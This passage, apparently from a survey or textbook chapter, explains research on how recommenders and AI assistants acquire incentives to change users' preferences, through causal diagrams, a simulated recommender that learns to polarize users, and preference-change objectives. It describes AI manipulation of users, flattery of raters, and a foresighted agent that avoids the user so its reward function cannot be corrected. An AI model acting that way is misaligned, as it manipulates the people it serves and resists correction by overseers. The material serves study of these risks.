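Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the score. In the recommender, opinion meets this condition because arrows lead from post to opinion to clicks. Clicks meet it too, but the designers want the agent to pursue clicks.

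There can be no incentive without such a chain. If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to the variable, the variable has the same value whatever the agent does, so replacing it with the value it would have had under another decision changes nothing. If no chain leads from the variable to the score, the replacement may change the variable but cannot change the score. Either way, U[X(d)] equals U. The argument uses no numbers, so the test is sound in the sense that when it rules out an incentive, there is none, whatever the numbers are.

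The test is also complete, meaning that whenever it finds a chain, some set of numbers produces the incentive. In the proof's example, the agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the chain copies the one before it, the score equals the last copy, and everything else is 0. The agent chooses 1, which gives a score of 1. Resetting any variable on the chain to the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0 lowers the score to 0, so there is an incentive on each of them.

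But those numbers were chosen for the proof, and a real system with the same arrows may have different ones. If polarized users clicked exactly as calm ones do, the agent would show the calm post and have no incentive on opinion. A designer who didn't know this would have drawn the same diagram. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive when there is no chain, but a chain shows only that one is possible. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, because it is the same whether a polarized user gives the polarizing post 5.1 clicks, 9 or 9,000.

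### Rewarding clicks from the original user

Designers can remove the incentive to change the user's opinion by breaking the causal path from post to opinion to score. They can't remove the arrow from post to opinion, because people react to what they read, so Everitt and colleagues remove the arrow from opinion to score. They reward the agent for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, not for her actual clicks. In the example, the model predicts 5 clicks for the calm post and 4 for the polarizing one, so the agent shows the calm post. The agent still has an incentive to get predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts she would like.

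The redesign works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would click on, excluding the effects of posts she has seen since. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

Ordinary click logs may not be good enough for this. Suppose earlier recommendations have polarized a quarter of the people in the logs, and the model predicts the average. It will predict 4.25 clicks for the calm post and 5.25 for the polarizing one, so the agent will polarize a calm user even though her actual clicks no longer count. With these numbers, the polarizing post has the higher prediction whenever polarized users make up more than an eighth of the data.

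Retraining the model can also bring the incentive back. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes a similar problem with actor-critic learning, a common training method in which an actor chooses actions that get a high score from a critic, and the critic learns to predict the real reward. In a diagram of the actor's choice alone, no chain leads through the state of the world to the actor's score. Yet the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world, because the critic's scores adjust to what actually happens there. The single-decision test is therefore reliable only if nothing else in the system adapts, and a click model that engineers keep updating with the user's latest clicks adapts much as the critic does.

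However, a model that nobody updates becomes outdated. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics of her own accord. A recommender that relies on the old model would keep showing her very little political content. To serve her well, the model would have to track the changes in her interests that would have happened anyway, but without depending on her actual behaviour, because the recommender affects it. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard this as an unsolved problem.

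Even with a perfect model, the agent can still change her opinion by accident. Suppose a third post would get 6 clicks from the original user and also polarize her. The redesigned agent will choose it for the 6 clicks, although it gains nothing from the polarization. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a forum post criticizing the redesign, warns that this kind of influence is especially likely when the opinion and the score are statistically related. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, adds the concept of an impact incentive, which covers influence on a variable whether it is a means to a higher score or only a side effect. The redesign removes the instrumental control incentive on opinion but can leave an impact incentive.

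### A simulated recommender learns to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning recommender acts on an incentive to change its users' opinions.

The analysis begins with a kind of recommender common in recent research, which records what it has shown each user and what the user clicked on. Two students may have identical records after clicking on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photos. The first student is more likely to enjoy the next article, which is about federal politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs another node for interests that the record doesn't show. Since reading can change those interests, a causal chain runs from each recommendation through the user's interests to later clicks and rewards.

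Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing the user's preferences. The system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make, under the same training, if recommendations did not affect later preferences.

They argue that the direct and counterfactual learners of the previous section cannot be applied to recommenders without changes. Those designs protect the process by which an agent learns its reward function, but a recommender's reward function is fixed and just counts clicks. The designs also assume that a person's hidden preferences do not affect the state of the world the agent acts in. A recommender's state consists largely of the user's clicks, which depend partly on her interests, and without them it would have nothing to learn from.

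In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 point per click. A user consists of three click probabilities, which the recommender never sees. A "strong left" user, for example, has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. The training population also includes a moderate left user, a centrist and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones.

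Showing a left-wing user a right-wing article multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the chance cannot rise above 75%. Showing right-wing users left-wing articles likewise raises their chance of clicking on right-wing ones, on average. The recommender's choices do not change the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarizing effect on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

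Polarizing a user can substantially increase clicks under these rules. The strong left user would click on an average of 12 out of 30 left-wing articles if nothing polarized her. If eight right-wing articles were enough to bring her to the ceiling, showing her those first and then 22 left-wing articles would get about 17 clicks.

The recommender learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the learned policy 10,000 times on each user. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of users they were. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarize the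 centrist, and from the start it mostly showed her articles she liked.

Once the recommender has learned a user's leanings, showing her right-wing articles she rarely clicks on makes little sense except for their effect on her later clicks. The policy's treatment of the centrist supports this interpretation. The policy also went through the same three phases with four kinds of user absent from its training. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because the recommender's only information about users is their click records, and the new users' records would look much like the old ones.

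A crude baseline policy recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck to whichever source had done best. It earned about as much reward as the trained policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept arriving at the polarizing policy even though a less manipulative one did nearly as well. But the baseline's random articles included some from the opposing side, so it polarized users too, though less systematically. The comparison therefore does not show that a recommender could have earned as much without polarizing users.

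The experimenters built in both the polarizing effect and the reward for exploiting it. They chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the optimal policy, because the deep-learning versions used in industry might have settled on a harmless policy even when tampering earned more reward. The experiment shows that a system can learn to polarize users from click counts, without seeing their opinions. It provides no evidence about whether real users respond as the simulated ones did or whether a commercial system would discover the strategy.

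### Missing arrows and later decisions

The path test is reliable only if the diagram is correct, and data from the running system may not be enough to draw a correct one. In the two-post example, the logs would contain only calm posts with 5 clicks and polarizing posts with 9. A diagram in which the post alone determines the clicks fits these logs perfectly, but it shows no incentive to change the user's opinion. To learn that the polarizing post gets only 4 clicks from a user who stays calm, someone would have to show her the post and keep her calm. Everitt and colleagues make the same point more generally with two diagrams that predict identical data under every policy but imply different incentives.

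They reply that designers often know the causal structure because they chose it. This is true of the arrows into a score that the designers define themselves, and that is one attraction of the redesign. But designers don't choose whether posts change people's opinions, or whether those opinions change what people click. Relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a causal diagram.

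The theorem is also limited to one decision, but a recommender makes many for each user. Analysts can treat the whole policy as a single decision, which fits the simulation above, but then they can't say which of the 30 recommendations carries the incentive. Or they can examine one recommendation and assume that the others follow a fixed rule. That assumption is doubtful, because a recommender that has just polarized a user can gain by changing what it shows her next. Carey's thesis discusses settings with several decisions, but its complete tests for control and impact incentives cover only one.

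### From incentive to intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of model to define intention, which an incentive alone does not establish. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to produce that outcome. Someone who waters her plants to make them grow would not bother if they were going to grow anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that the path test applies to intention too, so an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its score.

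By their definition, oddly, the agent choosing between the two posts intends the clicks but not the polarization. If the user were going to be polarized anyway, it would still show the polarizing post, because a polarized user gives that post 9 clicks and the calm post only 2. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead test for exploitation by supposing that posts have no effect on her opinion. The agent would then switch to the calm post, so by this test it does exploit her. The two tests give different answers here because the post that polarizes her is also the one that gets more clicks once she is polarized. In the simulation these are different articles. A recommender whose left-wing user was going to be polarized anyway could skip most of the right-wing articles, so it would intend the polarization by the first definition and exploit the user by Kasirzadeh and Evans's test.

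An outsider can apply Ward and colleagues' definition of intention without knowing the agent's goal, by guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, a language model. When someone with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the person to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the person added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They conclude that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance called.

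The same method can go badly wrong with a language model, because telling the model that an outcome has already happened also gives it information about the user. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive for a user, but refused when he added that he already knew how to make it. It more likely refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous, but the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him.

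## Serving initial, current or final preferences

To find an agent's incentives, a designer must first decide how to score the agent. This is hard when the score should reflect how well the agent serves someone whose preferences change. If a week of free coffee turns a tea drinker into a coffee drinker, her robot could serve the taste she started with, the taste she has each morning or the taste she ends up with. None of these choices is guaranteed to remove the robot's incentive to change her taste. Serving the taste she started with is the most promising choice, but it fails in ways that are easy to miss.

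### Decision problems in which preferences change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. An MDP has only one reward function, so it doesn't separate the different judgments someone might make of the same event at different times.

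In the paper that tells the story of Alice, Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It has a separate reward function for each cognitive state the person might be in, written R_θ for cognitive state θ. In the assistance game, θ stood for preferences that never change. In a DR-MDP it can change at every step, and the agent's actions can affect how. The transition rule is

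T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

which gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′ if the agent takes action a in s and θ.

Each reward function also covers situations in which the person is in a different cognitive state, so she can have a view now about how the agent should treat her after she changes her mind. Alice, for example, asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food.

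A designer could try to avoid the new formalism by making θ part of the state of an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues reply that this either leaves open which of the person's preferences count or implicitly judges each moment by the preferences the person has then. They also prove that once the designer has chosen an objective, an ordinary MDP can represent the problem, if necessary by storing the whole history in its state. The usual mathematics of planning therefore still applies when preferences change, but the designer still has to choose the objective.

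To say that an agent influenced someone, we need to say what we are comparing its behaviour with. Carroll and colleagues compare it with an inaction policy, under which the agent always does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive states develop differently from how they would under inaction. In symbols, every optimal policy π* must satisfy

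P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction),

where H is the horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards the agent takes into account. If even one optimal policy leaves this development unchanged, there is no influence incentive, because the agent loses nothing by following that policy.

An agent can have an influence incentive without an instrumental control incentive, as with the redesigned recommender that polarized its user only as a side effect. Conversely, a recommender that keeps a user calm to avoid losing clicks has an instrumental control incentive but no influence incentive if she would have stayed calm anyway. Carroll and colleagues defined influence incentives to include side effects because these can be as harmful as influence that raises the score.

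The definition requires specifying what counts as "doing nothing", which is awkward for a recommender that always has to show the user something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he remains one only as long as the system keeps it up. When the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He rates the system's actions as follows:

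| | System does nothing | System influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he has already become a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it, even if he has stopped being one, so no policy is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal according to every cognitive state the person could reach. In such a case, we must decide whose ratings count before we can say what the system should do. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws the same conclusion about AI alignment generally, calling it underdetermined without assumptions about which evolving preferences should count.

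One way to decide is by date. The system's total score is

Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

summed over all steps t. Under the real-time objective, θ is the person's cognitive state at each step (θ_t). Under the final-preference objective it is the cognitive state at the end (θ_H), and under the initial-preference objective the one at the start (θ₀). Over three steps, the totals for Bob are:

| Objective | Do nothing three times | Influence him three times |
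|---|---|---|
| Real-time, Bob starts out natural | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final-preference, Bob starts out natural | 3 × 10 = 30 | 3 × 100 = 300 |
| Initial-preference, Bob starts out natural | 3 × 10 = 30 | 3 × (−100) = −300 |
| Initial-preference, Bob starts out influenced | 3 × (−100) = −300 | 3 × 100 = 300 |

Under the real-time objective, natural Bob judges the first exposure and gives it −100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist and gives the next exposure 100. Over two steps, influencing him totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, influencing him totals 100 and doing nothing totals 30. The incentive therefore depends on how far ahead the system plans. If it plans over three or more steps, it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

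The final-preference objective makes influence worthwhile even in a single step. The system exposes Bob to a conspiracy theory, and the resulting Bob rates this 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. The objective doesn't count natural Bob's objection. The usual argument for trusting final preferences is that people's judgments improve with time and experience. That may justify trusting hindsight that the agent had no part in forming, but here the agent chooses which preferences Bob will have when he looks back.

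### Adding up the ratings of different selves

A defender of the real-time objective could accept the result and argue that the system should influence Bob because, if the numbers are right, his later satisfaction outweighs his initial displeasure. Carroll and colleagues reply that the defender is assuming that ratings from different moments can be added, and that a point means the same to natural Bob as to influenced Bob. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

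The defender might also say that the example understates natural Bob's objection. If he really dreads years as a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should become more negative as the number of years at stake increases, until the AI no longer gains from influencing him. But if each self can set its ratings to affect the outcome, influenced Bob could respond by raising his own, natural Bob could then lower his further, and so on without end.

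In a second example, the two selves agree. Suppose a person ordinarily rates inaction 5 and influence 0, but rates them 25 and 20 once she has been influenced. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points, so the case is not normatively ambiguous. Over three steps, leaving her alone totals 15 under the real-time objective. Influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because her influenced self rates both actions higher. The real-time objective therefore favours influencing her, even though both selves prefer inaction.

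The final-preference objective gives an even odder result. With the same numbers, the best plan is to leave her alone for two steps and influence her in the third. She then rates all three steps by her new preferences, for a total of 25 + 25 + 20 = 70. The agent has done almost nothing for her except make her rate the earlier steps more generously.

One could still defend influencing her if the ratings measured how well her life was going, since 20 is better than 5. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect her autonomy instead, because her selves agree. Their case seems stronger when the ratings come from a learned reward model, since an influenced person may just rate things more generously.

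### How serving initial preferences locks people in

A system that serves Bob's initial preferences can still have reason to influence him, even though nothing it does can alter what he wanted at the start. If Bob starts out natural, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep exposing him to conspiracy theories at every step, even though he would return to his natural state if it did nothing.

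This is lock-in, where the agent stops a person's preferences from changing as they otherwise would have. It counts as influence because Bob's preferences are compared with how they would have developed, not with what they were. If an accident returned him to his natural state, the agent would influence him again, against his wishes at the time.

The term comes from discussions of whether advanced AI could fix the values of entire societies in place. Carroll and colleagues apply it to one person using one system. Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences once and then trains on simulated conversations scored by those preferences. If the user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. Periodically relearning the user's preferences may not help, because someone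 whose preferences are locked in may ask for more of the same.

In a thought experiment based on the cooking game *Overcooked*, the objectives can produce opposite kinds of interference in the same task. A player and a robot put onions into pots and carry finished soups to a counter. The player cares about the score but also enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes her like it more. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who enjoys handling onions gets more enjoyment from each soup than someone who enjoys handling plates.

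Suppose the player starts out enjoying only the plates. Under the real-time objective, the robot can gain by blocking her way to the plates until she gives up, starts on the onions and comes to like them. Under the initial-preference objective, it has a reason to keep her away from the onions. She may notice that she could easily drop one into a pot on her way back across the kitchen, which would help the team's score. The robot blocks her, because she might develop a taste for onions and deliver fewer plates later. (Carroll and colleagues reason through these cases but do not simulate them.)

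### The writer's curse

Serving someone's initial preferences can also change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

Under the initial-preference objective, the assistant motivates Derek and never stops, because the ambitious Derek approves of a poet's life however miserable it is. The Derek who lives that life rates each step −10. The assistant would act the same way if he rated each step −10,000, because his later ratings don't count towards its score. The initial-preference objective can therefore produce results that are arbitrarily bad by the real-time standard.

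The real-time objective does well here because it leads the assistant to leave Derek alone. The final-preference objective produces a strange plan in which the assistant keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him. His old ambition returns in time for him to look back with approval on his life as a poet.

The assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences gains nothing from his misery, which is a side effect of giving him what he wanted. In another of the paper's examples, which the authors concede is rather implausible, the assistant has to change a man's preferences to satisfy his initial ones. The man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant that serves his initial preferences can get him to drink two units only by making him aim for three, which it does by making him anxious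 about dehydration. This raises his rating from −1 to 0 by his initial preferences, but the result is worth −5 by his new ones, because he is anxious and still falls short of his target.

Scoring the assistant by the man's initial preferences removes the arrow in the causal diagram from his later preferences to the score. But the assistant can still affect its reward by changing his target, because the new target affects his drinking, which affects the score. Fixing the date of the preferences is therefore not enough to rule out an incentive to change them, even for an agent that gains nothing from being judged more kindly.

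### Always planning by today's preferences

An agent could plan according to the person's current preferences and make a new plan when they change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* studies this approach as "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function, and traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. A current-RF agent judges next week's events by this week's preferences, unlike an agent with the real-time objective.

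How such an agent behaves depends on whether it foresees that it will later serve different preferences. Suppose the robot's owner likes tea this week and, if left alone, will like coffee next week. As before, serving her the drink she likes is worth 1 if it is tea and 3 if it is coffee. The robot can keep coffee out of the house, at a loss of 0.2, so that she never acquires the taste.

A current-RF robot without foresight plans as if it will still be making tea next week. By today's standard, it expects a total of 2 if it leaves her taste alone and 1.8 if it intervenes, so it doesn't intervene. Next week it finds that she likes coffee, makes a new plan and serves her coffee.

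A current-RF robot with foresight predicts that it will serve coffee next week if her taste changes. Its current reward function gives that coffee no value, so leaving her alone is worth only 1 in total. Keeping coffee out of the house is worth 1.8, so the robot does that. It does this to prevent its later self from serving a preference it does not value now.

Neither the real-time nor the initial-preference objective gives the robot this motive in the example. Under the real-time objective, letting her taste change is worth 1 + 3 = 4, so the robot has no reason to prevent the change. Under the initial-preference objective, the robot will make tea next week even if she then prefers coffee, so it doesn't need to protect her taste for tea.

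*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* works through the same contrast on a grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward function (RF) wrongly rewards rocks at first, but is corrected to reward diamonds if the agent passes the user. A current-RF agent with foresight avoids the user and gathers rocks. One without foresight has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. It may waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds.

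Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents would generally try to preserve their goals, much as the robot with foresight does. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a version of this for an agent that can rewrite its utility function, the rule it uses to value outcomes. The agent leaves the function unchanged if it judges possible changes by its current utility function and makes a change only when it is a strict improvement.

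*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that such behaviour depends on the agent's design. An agent reliably preserves its goal only if it foresees the effects of changing that goal and judges the future by its current one. An agent unaware that it can modify itself may modify itself by accident. An agent built to maximize whatever utility function it has at each moment has an incentive to change that function, for much the same reason that the real-time objective gives a system an incentive to change Bob.

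### A person's preferences are not a private program

An agent without foresight looks attractive because it lets people change their minds. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows that a current-RF agent without foresight has no reason to influence its reward function if two assumptions hold. The first is that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. The second is that the reward at each step depends only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is then in force.

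The first assumption can hold for a program stored inside a robot. It is much less plausible when the reward function represents a person's preferences, because people act on their preferences. The man in the water example drinks more when he aims for more, so an assistant that plans according to his present preferences still gains by raising his target. It can predict what he will do even if it doesn't foresee its own later goals.

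Carroll and colleagues also work out what current-RF agents without foresight would do in their other examples. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the agent keeps him one, as it would under the initial-preference objective. The agent motivates the ambitious Derek to write poetry but stops encouraging him once he hates it. This is better for Derek than the initial-preference objective, but it doesn't quite solve the problem, because his ambition returns when he stops writing and the agent will push him into poetry again.

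Foresight would have a different drawback. An assistant with foresight might protect its user's preferences from a manipulative salesman, but it could have the same reason to protect them from a persuasive friend or her own second thoughts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the choice about foresight depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents is more important than letting people change it.

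A designer may not get to make this choice deliberately. The paper cites analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a trial-and-error method that learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may naturally have foresight. The analyses also suggest that Q-learning, which assumes the agent will next take the action it currently estimates to be best, may naturally lack it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives Q-learning as an example of an agent that cannot predict how changing itself will affect its later behaviour. It adds that a learned reward function may itself reward being changed, in which case the argument for goal preservation fails even for an agent with foresight.

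### What existing training methods resemble

Developers rarely write down any of the three objectives. They choose how to collect feedback and how to train on it, and often don't consider that preferences might change in the process. Carroll and colleagues ask which objective each method comes closest to.

| Training method | Closest objective | When the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks or other engagement | Real-time | While using the system |
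| Chatbot trained over whole conversations, with a rating after each reply | Real-time | During the conversation |
| Chatbot trained over whole conversations, with one rating at the end | Final-preference | After the conversation has had its effect |
| Reward model learned beforehand, then used for training over long interactions | Initial-preference | Before the interactions |

Developers usually train language models with a reward model that learns from people's comparisons of finished responses. This method is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a step. If each word or word fragment is a step, the rater judges the response after reading all of it, and the method resembles the final-preference objective. If each complete response is a step, it resembles an objective that looks only one step ahead.

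The final-preference reading suggests why a system might flatter or deceive. A response can get a better rating by making the rater think well of it, whether by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. However, the rater is often not the user, and in that case training directly rewards influence on the rater, which doesn't establish that the system will influence its users in the same way.

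Carroll and colleagues say that these matches are informal. Their argument depends on three assumptions: the information available to the system is enough to determine the cognitive state of the person giving feedback, preferences change in the same way in different people, and training covers the range of people and situations the system will later meet. Real training data will rarely satisfy all three, so the reward model will more likely blend the judgments of many people in many states of mind. That blend is a fixed standard, so training on it can still produce influence incentives, as Derek's case shows. But it may not match what anyone wanted at any particular time.

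The comparison is most useful for finding possible problems. For example, it gives a developer who collects ratings at the end of conversations a reason to check whether the chatbot is changing how users judge it.

### Falling behind a changing world

An assistant can hold people back even if it has no incentive to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space, and so are the values that would serve that person best in current conditions. These conditions drift slowly and sometimes change abruptly. People learn from experience, follow their neighbours and explore a little at random, while each assistant pulls its user towards a running average of the user's past values.

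Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of this pull α. For one person and one assistant in steadily drifting conditions, they derive how far the person's values lag behind:

lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × drift per step,

where λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the person and w is how fast the person learns from experience. With the simulation's default values of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, someone whose assistant exerts no pull is 20 steps behind. The default pull of α = 0.1 doubles this to 40 steps.

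After a sudden change in conditions, populations with a stronger pull took longer to recover, especially if their assistants were slow to update. People also kept using the assistants, because trust in the model depends on how closely an assistant's values match their own, and it doesn't fall when both are equally out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". They find that updating assistants faster or weakening the pull while people adjust reduces the problem.

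The simulation doesn't test whether an assistant would learn to lock people in, because the experimenters built the pull into the model and the assistants don't optimize anything. The size of the effect also depends on settings the experimenters chose. The model also assumes that people are better off when their values keep up with prevailing conditions, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. If society were drifting towards weaker protection of human rights, for example, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might do some good.

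## How far ahead the agent plans

Under the real-time objective, whether a system gains from influencing Bob depends on its horizon, or how far ahead it plans. Researchers have disagreed about whether to shorten or lengthen the horizon. Some recommend reducing the incentive to influence him by making the agent myopic, so that it considers only the immediate reward. Others have found influence incentives with a horizon of a single step, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

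### What changes with the horizon

A longer horizon allows more kinds of influence. If it takes twenty steps to wear down someone's convictions, an agent whose training covers only ten steps at a time can't do it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of addiction, which a recommender cannot cause with one recommendation.

A longer horizon also gives the agent time to make up the reward it loses by influencing preferences. Russell's recommender, for example, makes up its lost clicks only if it counts clicks beyond the first month.

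The remaining effect works in the opposite direction. Some influence increases reward at first but reduces it later, and an agent with a short horizon doesn't account for the later loss.

These effects can combine so that shortening the horizon creates an incentive to influence people. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, falling by one each step after that. With a horizon of one step, influence is impossible. With two to five steps, it is possible but earns less than leaving the person alone. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and leaving the person alone is better from 16 steps on. A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would therefore create the incentive. Carroll and colleagues also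 give an example in which the best policy switches between influence and no influence with every added step, though they think such cases are very unlikely in practice.

### When a long horizon guarantees influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a fairly broad class of problems, the real-time objective favours influence whenever the horizon is long enough. These problems are finite and deterministic. The person starts in state s₀ with reward function θ₀, and one action, available in some state the agent can reach, permanently changes the reward function to θ₁.

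Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run from state s and reward function θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) × (total real-time reward over h steps), as h → ∞.

Let s′ be the state just after the shift. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for some positive ε, where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never cause the shift. Then, once the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy causes it.

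The proof compares a limited loss with a growing gain. The agent can bring about the shift in a limited number of steps, so it can lose only a limited amount on the way. After that, it earns on average over ε more per step than it could have without the shift. Russell's recommender gains 3 clicks a day from changing the woman's tastes. Even if it lost 300 clicks instead of 30 while making the change, it would recover them in a hundred days, so a system that counted clicks over several years would still make the change.

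The theorem doesn't imply that the shift is bad for the person. A language course that leaves someone with a lasting love of Italian films could meet the condition. So could an intervention that only makes someone rate everything more generously. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, but the real-time objective still favours influencing him.

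### Clickbait and the one-step recommender

Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example shows what a short horizon can hide. Clickbait gets a better response than ordinary news at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose the rewards are as follows, and that a disillusioned user stays that way:

| | Ordinary news | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 5 | 8 |
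| Disillusioned user | 2 | 1 |

A one-step agent shows the trusting user clickbait for 8 points. A two-step agent compares clickbait followed by news, worth 10, with news followed by clickbait, worth 13, so it starts with news. If it makes a new two-step plan after every recommendation, it will put off the clickbait forever. If instead the interaction has a fixed end, the agent will show news until the last step and then clickbait, because there are no later rewards for the user's disillusionment to reduce.

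Planning further ahead helps here only because the user's disappointment lowers the reward. The initial-preference objective uses the trusting user's ratings to score every step, so the agent always shows clickbait, however far ahead it plans.

Lengthening the horizon can also replace one problem with another. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube successfully tested longer horizons as a way to reduce clickbait. But a recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also plan far enough ahead to benefit from making people addicted. Shortening the horizon to prevent addiction may then bring the clickbait back.

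### Systems that only look myopic

The myopic objective tells the agent to choose, at each step t, the action that maximizes the expected value of

R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

with no term for later steps. The agent then has no reason to invest in a change that pays off later. It can still do harm. Like a current-RF agent without foresight, it keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one, and it motivates the ambitious Derek to write poetry. It also has no reason to avoid flattery, which can pay off straight away.

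It is also hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues discuss a recommender that YouTube used in 2016, which chose videos by their predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Each choice looks short-sighted because the system picks the video with the highest prediction without planning the ones after it.

Repeated retraining can make a recommender plan ahead even if it only picks one video at a time. Suppose a model predicts how long someone will keep watching after a given video. That time depends on what the system shows next, so the first model's predictions reflect the choices of whatever system produced its data. A recommender using those predictions picks the next video that would be best if the old system chose the rest. Engineers then collect data from the new recommender and retrain, and the next version picks the video that would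 be best if the improved system chose the rest. Repeating this cycle is called policy iteration, a standard way to solve long-horizon problems. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender ends up with the same policy that reinforcement learning over the whole session would have found.

Real recommenders may not get that far, because their predictions contain errors, their users change for other reasons, and engineers often filter and reorder the results to add variety. Nobody has measured how much these factors weaken the effect. Still, Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a system's effective horizon may be the longest one in the metric it predicts. That could be a session, or many months if the system predicts whether users stay subscribed.

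### An outer loop restores the incentive

A second training process wrapped around a myopic learner can have a similar effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that can change their own future inputs, a change they call auto-induced distributional shift. A news recommender can cause it by altering what its users like or by driving some of them away, and either may make later clicks easier to predict. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers crash less often.

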